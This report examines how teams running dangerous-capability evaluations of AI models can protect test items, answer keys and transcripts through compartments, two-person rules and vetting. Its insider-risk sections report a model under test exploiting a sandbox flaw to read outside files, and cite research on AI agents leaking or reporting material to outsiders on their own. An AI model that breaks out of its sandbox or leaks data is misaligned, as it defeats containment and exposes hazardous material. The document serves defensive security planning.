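# Compartments, Two-Person Rules and Personnel Vetting for Teams That Run Hazardous AI Evaluations

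## What the test material is, who handles it and what could go wrong

AI developers test whether their models could help someone build a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapon, usually before release. Government institutes and independent testing firms run similar tests. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of how models respond to risky biology requests, reports that most developers of the most advanced models now run private biosecurity evaluations. Testing a model for dangerous knowledge requires evaluators to write down dangerous questions, usually with the correct answers, and keep the model's replies. These questions, answers and replies carry some of the risk that the test measures.

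Governments have long used three controls to protect secrets. Compartments divide material so that people see only what their current task requires. Two-person rules prevent anyone from performing a sensitive act alone. Vetting means investigating people before they get access and continuing to check them afterwards. Whether these controls suit a hazardous evaluation team (the people who write, review, run, grade or report weapons-relevant tests) depends on what the team produces and who handles it.

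In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) argued that developers should test models for dangerous capabilities, but warned that the tests could also spread those capabilities. They named four things that might do this: the results, the test datasets, the techniques for drawing an ability out of a model, and models that researchers deliberately train to be dangerous.

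### One evaluation from threat model to storage

The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark (B3), from the firms Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group, is unusually well documented. Its developers began with a threat model, an account of who might attempt an attack, what they would have to do and where an AI model might help. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) divides this threat model into five levels: broad categories of activity, elements within them, specific tasks, the queries an attacker might have about a task, and the prompts, which are the exact words given to the AI model. It covers operational matters such as target selection as well as biology. The threat model is therefore sensitive before anyone has written a test item, and only the design team and its clients need to see all of it. The team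 did not describe its own earlier experiments, citing non-disclosure and security.

Item writing came next and produced 1,010 prompts. The team wanted prompts that ordinary search tools could not easily answer, and recorded why search fell short: the information might not be online, might take hours to collect or might need further analysis, or the search might return something wrong. Evaluators need that record to show that the model adds anything beyond search, but it is also a list of what an attacker would struggle to look up.

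Test items in other recent benchmarks can be much more than a line of text. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) contains 107 tasks, which 14 experts wrote and reviewed internally for accuracy and suitability. Most tasks came with data files, such as a genetic sequence or a protein structure, and in 46 of them the hazard was hidden in the data. In these cases the test item is a folder, and the reviewers' labels describing what is wrong with its contents serve as the answer key. Two computational biologists led the scenario design for *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026), with language models assisting. If a team uses a hosted model for this work, the hosting company also receives its drafts.

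The people who sit the test also see its material. For *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) paid biologists $200 per finished task to get human scores to compare with the models'. Thirteen worked on the most sensitive task, which concerns getting DNA orders past the screening that suppliers use to catch dangerous sequences. The researchers checked résumés for qualifications and used the screenshot feature of the freelancing site Upwork to confirm that nobody was using AI. The published paper omits the sensitive task's prompt as a precaution, but the thirteen outsiders had already had up to five hours with it.

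Running the test adds a new kind of asset, a model without the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes such a "helpful-only" version. Anthropic used an earlier snapshot of it for expert red teaming (people deliberately trying to get dangerous help), trials of how much the model assists participants, and some automated weapons tests, because refusals would have hidden what the model could do. The engineers and experts who take part in such tests can ask that model almost anything without being refused.

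They also generate many transcripts. Wintermute and colleagues ran 16 model configurations three times on every task, for a total of 5,136 runs, and their system recorded the conversation, tool calls and outputs of each. In the smaller B3 pilot, described in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 942 prompt-response pairs to grade after dropping refusals and obvious nonsense.

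In ABC-Bench, software grades the agent's output against set criteria. B3's answers are open-ended, so 15 experts graded them by hand through online tools. Each expert saw roughly 200 to 400 question-answer pairs and rated them for accuracy, completeness, novelty, how readily a user would accept the answer, and how hazardous the answer would be in public. Twelve graders used a database that showed all the benchmarks at once. The other three tried a tool that showed one benchmark at a time, but switched to the database after hitting a bug. The team built the second tool for ease of use, but it would also have improved security modestly by limiting what a grader could see at once.

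In Anthropic's red-teaming, experts developed whole catastrophic scenarios with the model, then scored each for feasibility and uplift (how much the model had added). MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, found that Anthropic's judgement about novel weapons depends mostly on these human-run exercises. People have therefore handled the most important evidence for that judgement more closely than the rest.

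Reports go to the managers who decide on release, sometimes to government agencies, and in a less detailed form to the public. People disagree about how much detail the public version should leave out. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a reporting standard under which a report should include one example question with a sample answer. A follow-up, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), criticized Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4 report for describing a private 33-question bioweapons test in too little detail for readers to interpret the score.

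Everything else goes into storage, often for a long time, because developers run the same tests on model after model. Wintermute and colleagues released two example tasks and keep the full set under restricted access. Restricting access is harder when several organisations contributed to the material. The chemical and biological section of Anthropic's card names six outside organisations that supplied or helped build its tests and exercises: SecureBio, Deloitte, Signature Science, the Center for AI Safety, Dyno Therapeutics and Frontier Design Group. Each may hold copies of the part it worked on.

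### Which artefacts are most dangerous

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) is the closest thing to an industry ranking of this material by sensitivity. The Forum, a body of AI developers, drew it up with outside experts. Under its tiers, general methods, headline findings and a redacted example question would be public. Full threat models and detailed methods would go only to trusted networks. Specific model vulnerabilities and private datasets would go only to the few parties who need them to make a decision.

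These tiers work for deciding what to publish, but they are too coarse for deciding who inside an organisation may open what. The category "private datasets" covers both a bare question and its answer key, and the tiers do not mention transcripts. The table ranks artefacts from most to least hazardous, based on how much work would remain for someone who stole them. This ranking is a judgement, and particular cases may not fit it.

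| Artefact | What a thief gains | What the test loses |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a model with safeguards reduced, and the methods for eliciting its abilities | Answers to questions the team never wrote | Little, if the items stay secret |
| Graded transcripts, red-team scenarios and failure analyses | Detailed answers, with expert marks showing what is right and what needs repair | The items that appear in them |
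| Answer keys, scoring guides and automated graders | Checked answers, or a means of checking one's own attempts | Most of its value |
| Ungraded transcripts | Detailed answers of unknown quality | The items that appear in them |
| Full threat models and notes on why search fails | A map of the route and its hard parts | Some warning of future items |
| Questions without answers | Hints about what matters | Most of its value |
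| Summary scores | An idea of which model to try | Almost nothing |

An answer key is more sensitive than the questions alone because it contains the hazardous information itself, already checked by an expert. A transcript of an agent at work can be more sensitive still, since it records the order of the steps and the mistakes the model corrected along the way. Because the B3 dataset has no official answers, Ackerman and colleagues judged the hazard low enough to name real high-risk bacteria in the prompts, where many other benchmarks use harmless stand-ins.

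A graded transcript ranks far above a raw one because models make errors that a thief may not notice without the grading. Anthropic's reviewers found scaling errors of an order of magnitude, and yield and dose figures that were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such errors, while others tended to carry them forward. An untrained thief is likely to carry them forward too, unless he also has the reviewers' notes. A failure analysis may therefore be the most useful page in the file if it shows which figure was wrong and why, even though it seems safe because it records what the model could not do. Grading also identifies the riskier prompts. In B3, the scores were used to pick out 124 prompts whose answers crossed a risk threshold, and Ackerman and colleagues chose not to list them.

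There are exceptions at both ends of the table. A question with a hazardous data file attached is more sensitive than a bare question, and a thousand questions arranged along the path to an attack reveal more than any one of them. An automated grader is less useful to a thief if it is inaccurate. Anthropic intends to retire its DNA-screening test partly because the scoring may pass some designs that would not work and exclude some valid approaches. Even a result alone can be dangerous. Shevlane and colleagues repeat the remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. For a similar reason, the B3 team withheld the name of its pilot model, which had refused only about 8 per cent of the prompts.

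### Harm to the world and harm to the test

The table includes two kinds of damage, and teams that treat them as one will protect the wrong things. Disclosing weapons knowledge harms people outside the laboratory and cannot be undone. If test items leak onto the web and then into a model's training data, the model's score may no longer be a valid measure of its abilities. Shevlane and colleagues advised developers and auditors to consider keeping some evaluations private for this reason.

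Whether leaked test material makes a model look more or less dangerous than it is depends on the test. A model that has memorised the answers to a knowledge test looks more dangerous. If a developer trains a model on leaked prompts from a refusal test, the model declines those prompts but may still answer similar ones, so it looks safer than it is, which is the worse error for anyone deciding whether to release it.

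The two harms, spoiling a test and helping an attacker, often occur separately. One ABC-Bench task asks an agent to program a laboratory robot for a routine, well-published procedure. Leaking a private version of such a task would ruin it as a test but give an attacker very little. A retired test no longer has any measurement value, but its answer key is as hazardous as before. A team that deletes or unlocks old material because nobody uses it any more has confused the two harms. Publishing an example also requires weighing both. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* argues that releasing a single item keeps many of the benefits of a private test, which seems right for the measurement as long as the item is mild.

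### Insiders and intruders

An insider is a person with authorised access who misuses it deliberately, is coerced or deceived into misusing it, or leaks material through carelessness. In an evaluation like B3, a malicious grader could copy the highest-scoring answers to sell them. Someone could coerce an item writer by threatening her family, or deceive her by posing as a journal editor who needs supporting data. A careless reviewer might paste an item into an ordinary chatbot to tidy the wording, and so send it outside the organisation.

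Few of these people need to be employees. The graders, item writers and paid test-takers described above include outside experts who work for a few days or weeks, often remotely and on their own machines. Shevlane and colleagues count both staff and contractors as insiders, and in evaluation work the contractors may well outnumber the staff.

An outside intruder has no authorised access and must gain it another way, such as by exploiting a software flaw or stealing a password. In practice, intruders and insiders can be hard to tell apart. An intruder using a grader's password looks like the grader in the access log, and one who persuades the grader to send the file is working through a deceived insider. The distinction still matters for choosing controls, because vetting may catch a would-be thief during hiring but does little about carelessness and nothing about a stolen password. A compartment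 limits how much a thief, a careless insider or an intruder can reach.

Shevlane and colleagues also listed the model itself as a possible vector of harm, which looked speculative in 2023. An outside partner testing Mythos 5.1 later saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment it was running in, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. Still, background checks won't protect answer keys that a team keeps within reach of the model under test.

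### Levels, clearances, need-to-know and compartments

People use these four terms loosely, so an example helps to distinguish them. Ruth Amsel is a fictional microbiologist at an AI company that does some joint work with a US government agency. The agency sponsored her for a security clearance, found her eligible and granted it at the Secret level.

*The Personnel Vetting Process*, a guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, describes the three American levels of classified information. Each level depends on the harm to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. A person's clearance sets the highest level of information they may see. Amsel's clearance does not allow her to see a Top Secret report, however relevant it is to her work.

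Need-to-know depends on a person's task. Amsel is helping with a joint chemical test, so she may read the Secret papers for it. She may not open a Secret report on a nuclear test, even though her clearance covers that level, because she has no part in that test. Walsh and colleagues explain that access requires three things: a finding that the person is eligible, a clearance granted by the sponsoring agency, and a validated need to know the specific information.

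A compartment is a body of material with its own list of people allowed access to it. The best-known American case is Sensitive Compartmented Information, which gives people who already hold Top Secret clearances access to specific material inside a control system. Outsiders often take it for a level above Top Secret, but Walsh and colleagues are clear that it is not a level. Amsel would need a higher clearance and then a read-in, the formal admission of a named person.

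Back at the company, she writes virology questions for its private test. She has access to the compartment that holds the answer keys, but not to the one that holds red-team transcripts. Her government clearance makes no difference. A colleague who has never applied for a clearance has access to the transcripts because he grades them.

He can be there because most company test material is unclassified. The American classification system covers information that the government owns, produces or controls, so test items that a company's staff and contractors write from open literature normally fall outside it, however dangerous they are. Government rules on storage, access and vetting therefore do not apply automatically, although a contract or joint project can impose them, and other laws such as export controls may still apply. Only a government agency can issue a clearance, after an investigation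 that neither the employee nor the company can carry out. The company decides how to protect the answer keys Amsel writes, and it can run background checks, write confidentiality terms and keep its own access lists.

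## Dividing test material by need-to-know

A company that keeps its own access lists can copy the government's procedure for compartments without classifying anything. The obvious model is Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), which covers intelligence sources, methods and analysis. Much of the SCI system is keeping records that show at any time who may read the material and why.

### How a government compartment works

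The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's current directive, *Controlled Access Programs*, requires a written case for each new compartment, which only the Director or the principal deputy can approve. Unless a statute requires the compartment, the case must show that the information is exceptionally vulnerable or threatened and that the normal rules for classified material cannot protect it. Officials must also consider whether a simpler restriction would be enough and whether the compartment would hinder operations. Agencies must keep the number of compartments to "an absolute minimum".

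Each agency that runs compartments appoints a programme manager as their owner. The 2015 version of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Controlled Access Programs* made owners responsible for deciding who had a need to know and for training the officers who enforced the rules, and gave them five business days to grant a request or explain a refusal. Where an ordinary list of readers is too loose, the Director can approve a cap on the number of readers or a list of specific names and positions.

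The US Department of Defense's *Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) Administrative Security Manual* (2012) sets out how a government employee gains access to SCI. Security staff interview the candidate, a senior official confirms the need to know, and an adjudicator finds the candidate eligible. The candidate then signs a nondisclosure statement and receives the read-in briefing, which covers what needs protecting, how to report problems and how to check whether a colleague has access. Nobody has a need to know "solely by virtue of rank, title, or position". People who need access for one specific task get it for at most 180 days, with the end date recorded in advance, and consultants get only the information named in their agreement.

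When someone's duties change and they no longer need access, the security officer cancels it and debriefs them, which is called "reading out". During the debriefing, the person reads the relevant criminal laws, acknowledges a continuing duty of secrecy and signs a form. The nondisclosure statement remains binding for the rest of the person's life.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Protection of Classified National Intelligence, Including Sensitive Compartmented Information* (2013) allows staff to store, use or discuss SCI only in facilities that meet a common security standard. On computers, the preferred way to separate compartments under the 2015 directive was to use software controls rather than build a separate network for each.

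A central database records every admission, and the 2015 directive gave officials two business days to update it after a change. The government tracks individual documents less strictly. According to a US Army list of policies, a 2006 policy change dropped the requirement to give each SCI document an accountability number. The same change ended "proximity access", a form of approval for people who only worked near the material.

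Agencies must review at least quarterly whether each compartment should still exist, and the Director must revalidate it every year. Otherwise the compartment closes, and its contents move to another valid compartment or back under ordinary rules. These reviews address the concern that compartments keep intelligence from people who need it for their jobs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlled Access Programs of the Intelligence Community* (2022), members of Congress raised this concern, and Congress now requires annual reports on compartments.

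### The same procedure for answer keys

Suppose Ruth Amsel's company sets up a compartment for its virology answer keys. The compartment's owner should understand the tests well enough to judge requests for access, so the head of biology testing would be a suitable choice. A security officer would have to take each applicant's word for what the job requires. The owner writes half a page on what the compartment holds, what harm a leak would do and why ordinary project permissions are too weak.

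Her list gives every reader's name, task and end date. Amsel's entry might list her as writing and correcting virology items until March. At her read-in she learns where she may open the keys, which AI tools she may use on them and whom to ask before discussing them with a colleague. The company keeps the keys in their own encrypted store, with separate backups and a separate search index. Because the material is digital, the company can record every time someone opens or exports a file, which the government gave up doing on paper.

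The owner reviews the list each quarter and removes anyone whose task has ended. Readers lose access the day they leave, and departing contractors also confirm in writing that no copies remain. The five-day limit on requests is also worth copying, because people who wait a month for an answer tend to ask a friend for the file.

A company also needs a rule for emergencies. The government's rule lets an agency head show SCI to people who are not otherwise eligible, but only for imminent threats to life or defence of the homeland. The agency must remove what it can, tell as few people as possible and report the disclosure within 24 hours. An upcoming model launch would not meet that standard, and a company should decide in advance what would.

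### Where to draw the lines

Dividing a suite by weapon domain disrupts work the least. Chemists lose access to the virology tests and virologists to the chemical ones, but few of them could have graded the other group's work anyway. The division mainly affects generalists, such as the people who develop ways of drawing abilities out of models and those who compare results across domains. Nobody can read both sets of transcripts to check whether a high score in chemistry means the same as a high score in biology. Tests on toxins, which are poisons made by living things, must either go in one compartment or have readers from two. The protection is fairly weak, because a virologist who decides to leak still has the material for every step in that domain.

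Dividing the material by step of the threat pathway deals with that weakness. The levels of B3's threat model can serve as the boundaries, so someone who works on production items would never see the ones on target selection. But nearly everyone loses access to the other steps, including the senior experts whose main value is knowing how the steps fit together. They can no longer judge whether a model could help a novice through the whole pathway, or notice that an early mistake makes a later answer worthless. Red-teaming of whole scenarios, Anthropic's main evidence on novel weapons, becomes impossible. The steps also differ in value, so if textbooks cover four of five steps, whoever has access to the fifth has nearly everything worth stealing.

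A team can instead separate artefacts, with questions in one compartment, answer keys in another and transcripts in a third. The engineers who run the tests then can't see the answer keys, and item writers can't see the transcripts, so a writer won't find out that models keep misreading her question. Engineers need at least some transcripts, because otherwise they can't tell a wrong answer from a crashed tool. Human grading can't be divided this way, because a grader needs the question, the reply and usually the key side by side. Automatic scoring, as in ABC-Bench, helps because the software can use the key and release only a score.

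Under division by role, writers, reviewers, engineers, graders and report authors each get a fixed bundle of material. Anyone who does two of these jobs, which in a small team is most people, has to give one up or join two access lists. Nobody can follow an item from first draft to published score, and a grader cannot stand in for a sick reviewer without a new read-in. Senior managers also lose access if the company adopts the Pentagon's rule that rank alone does not justify it. They can usually decide on a release from scores and a summary, and if the decision depends on one transcript, its owner can give them access to it for a week. Someone who moves from writing to grading will keep both sets of permissions unless somebody removes the old ones.

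Combining these schemes quickly adds administrative work. Four weapon domains and three types of artefact make twelve compartments, each with an owner, an access list and a quarterly review, and a team of 60 would struggle to run them all properly. A team can sensibly start by separating answer keys and transcripts from everything else, because they carry most of the hazard, and then divide those two by domain. Division by step suits full threat models and archives of old tests, which few people need to read from end to end. Every extra boundary makes internal review and outside testing harder, so a team should be able to name the leak that each one is meant to limit.

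### What division does to the odds

Suppose 60 people can read a whole test suite, and each has a 0.5 per cent chance per year of leaking what they can read, independently of the others. If p is one person's chance of leaking and n is the number of people, the chance that nobody leaks in a given year is (1−p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is therefore 1−(1−p)^n, or about 26 per cent in this example.

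The table compares this with three alternatives. In "Five groups", the company splits the suite into five equal parts and gives each to a separate group.

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one leak in a year | Share lost per leak | Average share lost per year | Chance of losing everything in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people read everything | 26% | All | 26% | 26% |
| 60 people in five groups of 12 | 26% | One fifth | 6% | Under one in a million |
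| 12 people read everything | 6% | All | 6% | 6% |
| 12 people in five groups of two or three | 6% | One fifth | 1% | Under one in a million |

Dividing 60 people into five groups, each with access to a fifth of the test material, makes each leak smaller but no less likely, because all 60 people still have something to leak. Giving only 12 people access to all the material makes leaks rarer, but each one exposes everything. Both measures reduce the average amount leaked equally, so the choice depends on whether frequent partial leaks or rare complete ones would do more harm.

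The five groups protect the test better, because if a fifth of the items leak, the other four fifths still measure something. To protect the world, it will often be better to have fewer readers, since a thief may want only one good answer, and a fifth of a thousand answers is still two hundred. The US Department of Defense (2013) limits its special access programmes to the minimum number of people needed to carry them out.

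The result depends heavily on the assumed rate. If each person has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking in a year, a team of 60 has about a 6 per cent chance of a leak that year. If each person's chance is 2 per cent, the team's is about 70 per cent.

The "one in a million" entries are the least reliable, because they depend entirely on the assumption that people leak independently. A single administrator who can open all five parts raises the chance of losing everything to at least 0.5 per cent, about 7,000 times the calculated figure for the five groups of 12. Colleagues also share managers, friends and grievances. A recruiter who wins over one of them may be introduced to another, and one fraudulent email can deceive several people.

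If each person's own chance of leaking stays at 0.5 per cent, such links make a leak less likely in any given year but worse when it happens. In the extreme case where all 60 people act together or not at all, the chance of a leak is only 0.5 per cent, but the division into five groups protects nothing. Links can also raise the individual chance, for example if one person's leak to the press encourages others. Compartments may also change the individual chance. A leaker is easier to identify among 12 people than among 60, which should deter some, but awkward rules may lead others to keep private copies.

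### Tents at OpenAI and levels for pathogen data

The best-known compartments inside an AI company are OpenAI's, created under a policy called "information tenting". The Financial Times described them in July 2025, in a report summarised by SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). Employees could work only on projects for which they had specific permission, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* explains. While the company was developing its o1 model under the codename Strawberry, team members could discuss it only with colleagues who had also been given access. The restrictions covered conversations in shared office space as well as files, according to McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*.

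All these accounts go back to one newspaper report that relied on unnamed people close to the company. They are decent evidence that the policy existed but weaker evidence of how closely anyone followed it. The practice seems to have lasted. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a second Financial Times report, from November 2026, that OpenAI closes off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles. At Meta, other staff cannot enter the Superintelligence Lab's building, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

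OpenAI built its tents to protect commercial research. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* notes that the company sped up the changes after the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. Commercial research doesn't need protection for as long as weapons-related material does. A trade secret loses value as competitors work it out for themselves, so a tent that delays a leak by a year may be enough. An answer key that would help someone make a weapon remains about as dangerous after ten years.

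*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting newly created pathogen data by hazard into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), based on what an AI model could learn from training on it.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Condition of access | Examples of added controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing on the list below; this covers the vast majority of biological data | None | Optional monitoring |
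| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access | Access logs, alerts for unusual behaviour, download limits |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range and evasion of detection, in virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Accredited identity | Hardware keys, hidden watermarks |
| BDL-3 | Transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and resistance to treatment, in families likely to infect humans | Approval of the particular use | Secure research environments, decoy data |
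| BDL-4 | Versions of transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion enhanced beyond known natural strains, in families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening beforehand | Full provenance records, facial recognition |

Some evidence supports the idea. Bloomfield and colleagues point to two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, that performed worse on virus tasks when their developers left certain viral data out of training. They also acknowledge that some models predict how well a virus will do from its genetic sequence alone, without the experimental data restricted at the upper levels. If that approach turns out to work broadly, the levels would need revision.

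The levels do not transfer directly to test items. Much of an answer key is prose about procedures, and a literal reading of the levels would often put it in BDL-0, however dangerous it is. The levels also set only the strength of protection, and nothing in the scheme keeps a reader of one BDL-4 dataset away from another. An evaluation team needs a list of readers as well as a grade for each item.

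Some of the controls are still worth adopting. In a secure research environment, users send their code to the data, and staff check the results before anything leaves. Automated tests could run this way, with only the scores released. Download limits would stop a grader from copying the whole archive in one evening, and an alert could flag someone who starts downloading heavily a week before leaving the job. Bloomfield and colleagues also want classification rules that leave little room for local opinion, guaranteed deadlines for decisions, and a way to appeal. A company could offer its own researchers all three.

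### Where compartments break

Test software copies test material into places that the access list doesn't cover. A single run may leave the prompt and the reply in an execution log, a crash report and a debugging dashboard, where whoever maintains those systems can read them. Each log therefore needs the same restrictions as the most sensitive item in it. A shared code repository can cause the same problem across a whole company. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), OpenAI kept most of its code in one repository, and anyone with access could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their work. OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls. The size and complexity of the shared repository may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now sift through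 that much material.

Administrators are harder to restrict, because somebody has to run the servers. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Glossary of Security Terms and Definitions* (2008) defines access as the "ability or opportunity to obtain knowledge" of the information. By that definition, an administrator who can open every file has access to every compartment, even if she never looks. Encryption helps if the compartment's owner holds the keys. Confidential computing, which processes data inside protected hardware that administrators cannot see into, can also help. However, it needs special equipment, and Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that it can hide data durably during research. A team can also require a second person's approval before an administrator opens anything.

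Grading tools tend to bring together material that the compartments keep separate. For example, most of the B3 graders used a database that showed every benchmark. A tool that calls a commercial language model to help with scoring is worse, because it sends the question, the answer key and the reply together to another company.

The owner can't see what happens to material once a contractor has it. The Pentagon's rule that consultants see only what their contract specifies is easy to adopt, but it covers only what the company hands over, not who can open the file on the contractor's server. The contract needs to require the contractor to keep a list of people with access too, and to give the owner a right to inspect it.

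A debriefing, or read-out, ends someone's access to the files but doesn't erase what they remember, which is why the government wants a promise that lasts for life. In the worked example, suppose four of the 12 readers leave each year and the company replaces them. After three years, 24 people know the contents or knew them when they left. If former readers leak at the same rate as current ones, the yearly chance of a leak has risen from 6 per cent to about 11 per cent, while the access list still shows 12 names. Replacing items regularly protects the test against these leaks, but doesn't protect the public from hazardous information in the old items.

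SCI rules cover discussion as well as storage, because secrets can also leak through conversation. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), he had no authority to enter the room or attend its meetings, which often covered highly confidential technical work. No court has tested these allegations, but they illustrate the risk. If a team locks up its transcripts and then reviews the worst ones aloud in an ordinary meeting room, it leaves them exposed to people outside the compartment.

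A newer weakness is specific to AI testing. An engineer who may not see the answer keys but can use the helpful-only model, the version without refusals, can ask it the test questions. The better the model does on the test, the less protection comes from locking the answer key. Locking it still helps, because the engineer can't check the model's answers against it. But restricting access to the answer keys does little unless access to the helpful-only model is limited to at least as few people.

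AI agents now read test items at every stage, as they help draft questions, run the software that administers tests, and grade replies. Few access lists include them. The usual danger is an assistant that can search everything the company has and answers anyone who asks. AsiaOne reports that, according to a court filing, the engineer in the recording case also used an AI tool for OpenAI staff to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. If such a tool indexes the answer keys, every employee in effect has access to them. An agent should therefore get no more access than the person who started it, and carry no memory from one compartment into another.

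Agents can also leak material without anyone asking them to. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments should treat AI models with authorised access as potential insiders. It covers accidental "spills" as well as deliberate leaks, such as a model deciding on its own to report something to outsiders. Most of the deliberate cases come from controlled experiments, and the paper accepts that models may not behave that way in normal use. An accidental spill can happen whatever the agent's goals are, for example when it pastes an answer key into a web search while checking a reference.

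Pistillo and colleagues found that most existing insider rules refer to "a person" or to "personnel" and so may not cover models. A hazardous evaluation team can close that gap in its own rules by giving each agent a named entry on the list, with a task, an end date and a human responsible for it. The leak arithmetic for people does not apply to agents, because copies of one model share the same flaws. If a team runs sixty copies, a trick that gets an answer key out of one will probably work on the rest.

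## What compartments do to test quality and collaboration

An access list also keeps out people who would have improved the test. The team may never notice the loss, because a colleague who would have spotted an error in the answer key doesn't know the key exists.

### Mistakes inside a closed team

Suppose the writers in Ruth Amsel's compartment made mistakes in ten of their 200 answer keys. If each reviewer independently catches half of the errors, one reviewer leaves five wrong keys and three reviewers leave about one. Five wrong keys hardly affect a weak model's results, but a model that knows 95 per cent of the answers will fail about ten items through ignorance and nearly five more because the key is wrong. The team's mistakes then account for about a third of its apparent failures. Wrong keys usually make a model look less capable than it is, and they distort the results most for the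 strongest models.

Few people can check these answer keys, even when access is unrestricted. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) cites results from the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark on troubleshooting laboratory work. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. A compartment that admits two virologists may therefore include nobody who can tell whether a particular answer key is right.

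The team can read in a reviewer from another team, who answers a sample of questions before seeing the keys, because people who have seen the official answer tend to find it reasonable. At the 0.5 per cent leak rate used earlier, adding a thirteenth reader raises the yearly risk of a leak from 5.8 to 6.3 per cent. The loss of the reviewer's time is probably the bigger drawback, since a specialist who spends a week checking keys isn't writing or grading anything.

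Teams that can't see each other's work may also duplicate it. If a company separates its chemical tests from its biological ones, both teams may pay experts to write items on toxins, and both may make the same mistake in prompting the model. A catalogue open to all evaluation staff would prevent much of this by listing each test's subject, format, size and owner, but not its items. However, a detailed catalogue reveals what the company considers dangerous and where it has no test. Vaguer entries are safer but hide some overlaps. Some duplication is worth keeping, because two teams that reach the same result independently provide better evidence than one.

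Companies also duplicate each other's work. Ho and Berg found that outsiders rarely knew how one developer's model would perform on another developer's test, except on public benchmarks that had become too easy. Organisations can work together on this material. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied whether language models help novices more than the internet alone does, and had 19 authors from Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley. With compartments, each organisation in such a study would need its own access list, and citizenship rules could exclude some researchers.

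Compartments cause a different problem for safeguard engineers, who build the filters that block dangerous requests. Without the transcripts, they may learn that a model gave dangerous help on 14 items but not what that help looked like, so they have to guess what to block. Results from the chemistry benchmark DualChem suggest that a broad label such as "dual-use" (meaning that the same knowledge has good and bad uses) won't help them much in deciding which requests to block. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that models often recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose and answered it anyway, and that their ratings of how serious each case was agreed only weakly with experts' ratings.

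Graders can write derived summaries for these engineers that describe the kind of help the model gave and replace the dangerous details with harmless stand-ins. Engineers can also send their filter into the compartment, where software runs it on the real transcripts and reports how many it missed in each category. Both methods take graders' time and slow the work, and a filter that catches the stand-ins may miss the real details. It is usually better to give one safeguard engineer access to the compartment as well, so that they can study the misses and tell colleagues in general terms what to fix. Keeping that engineer out slightly lowers the risk of a leak but makes the released model more likely to give the same information to anyone who asks.

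Managers who decide whether to release a model may receive scores they have no way to question. Ho and Berg give an example from Anthropic's published report on Claude Opus 4. The company said that in its bioweapons trial, a fivefold improvement over people using only the internet would indicate significant additional risk. The internet-only group scored 25 per cent, so the threshold seems to be 125 per cent, but the report didn't say whether scores could exceed 100 per cent. A manager without the scoring guide couldn't interpret that threshold either. Interpreting a score is even harder when a government runs a classified test and gives the developer's managers only the result.

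A time-limited read-in lets a manager examine the scoring guide and the few transcripts that the decision depends on. Most managers will need a scientific adviser, so a read-in usually adds two readers. It also puts the graders' independence at risk, because a manager who wants to release the model will know which marginal judgements to dispute. A simpler step, which should come first, is to attach a page to every score giving the range of possible scores, how hard the team tried to draw out the model's abilities and how often graders disagreed. None of this information would help anyone make a weapon.

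### How much of the secrecy is about hazard

Writing for the research group Epoch AI in June 2025, Ho and Berg reviewed what eight AI developers had published about their biological tests. They found nothing from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek, even though they counted a model as evaluated if its developer gave just a line or two on methods and results. Anthropic published the most, with ten evaluations for Claude Opus 4. OpenAI reported four for its o3 and o4-mini models, and Google DeepMind and Meta gave even less detail.

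Automatically graded benchmarks of all kinds made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Readers could interpret the benchmarks that had public descriptions and example questions, but models already had close to perfect scores on most of those. Most of the other evaluations came with so little detail that Ho and Berg had to rely largely on the companies' claims about them.

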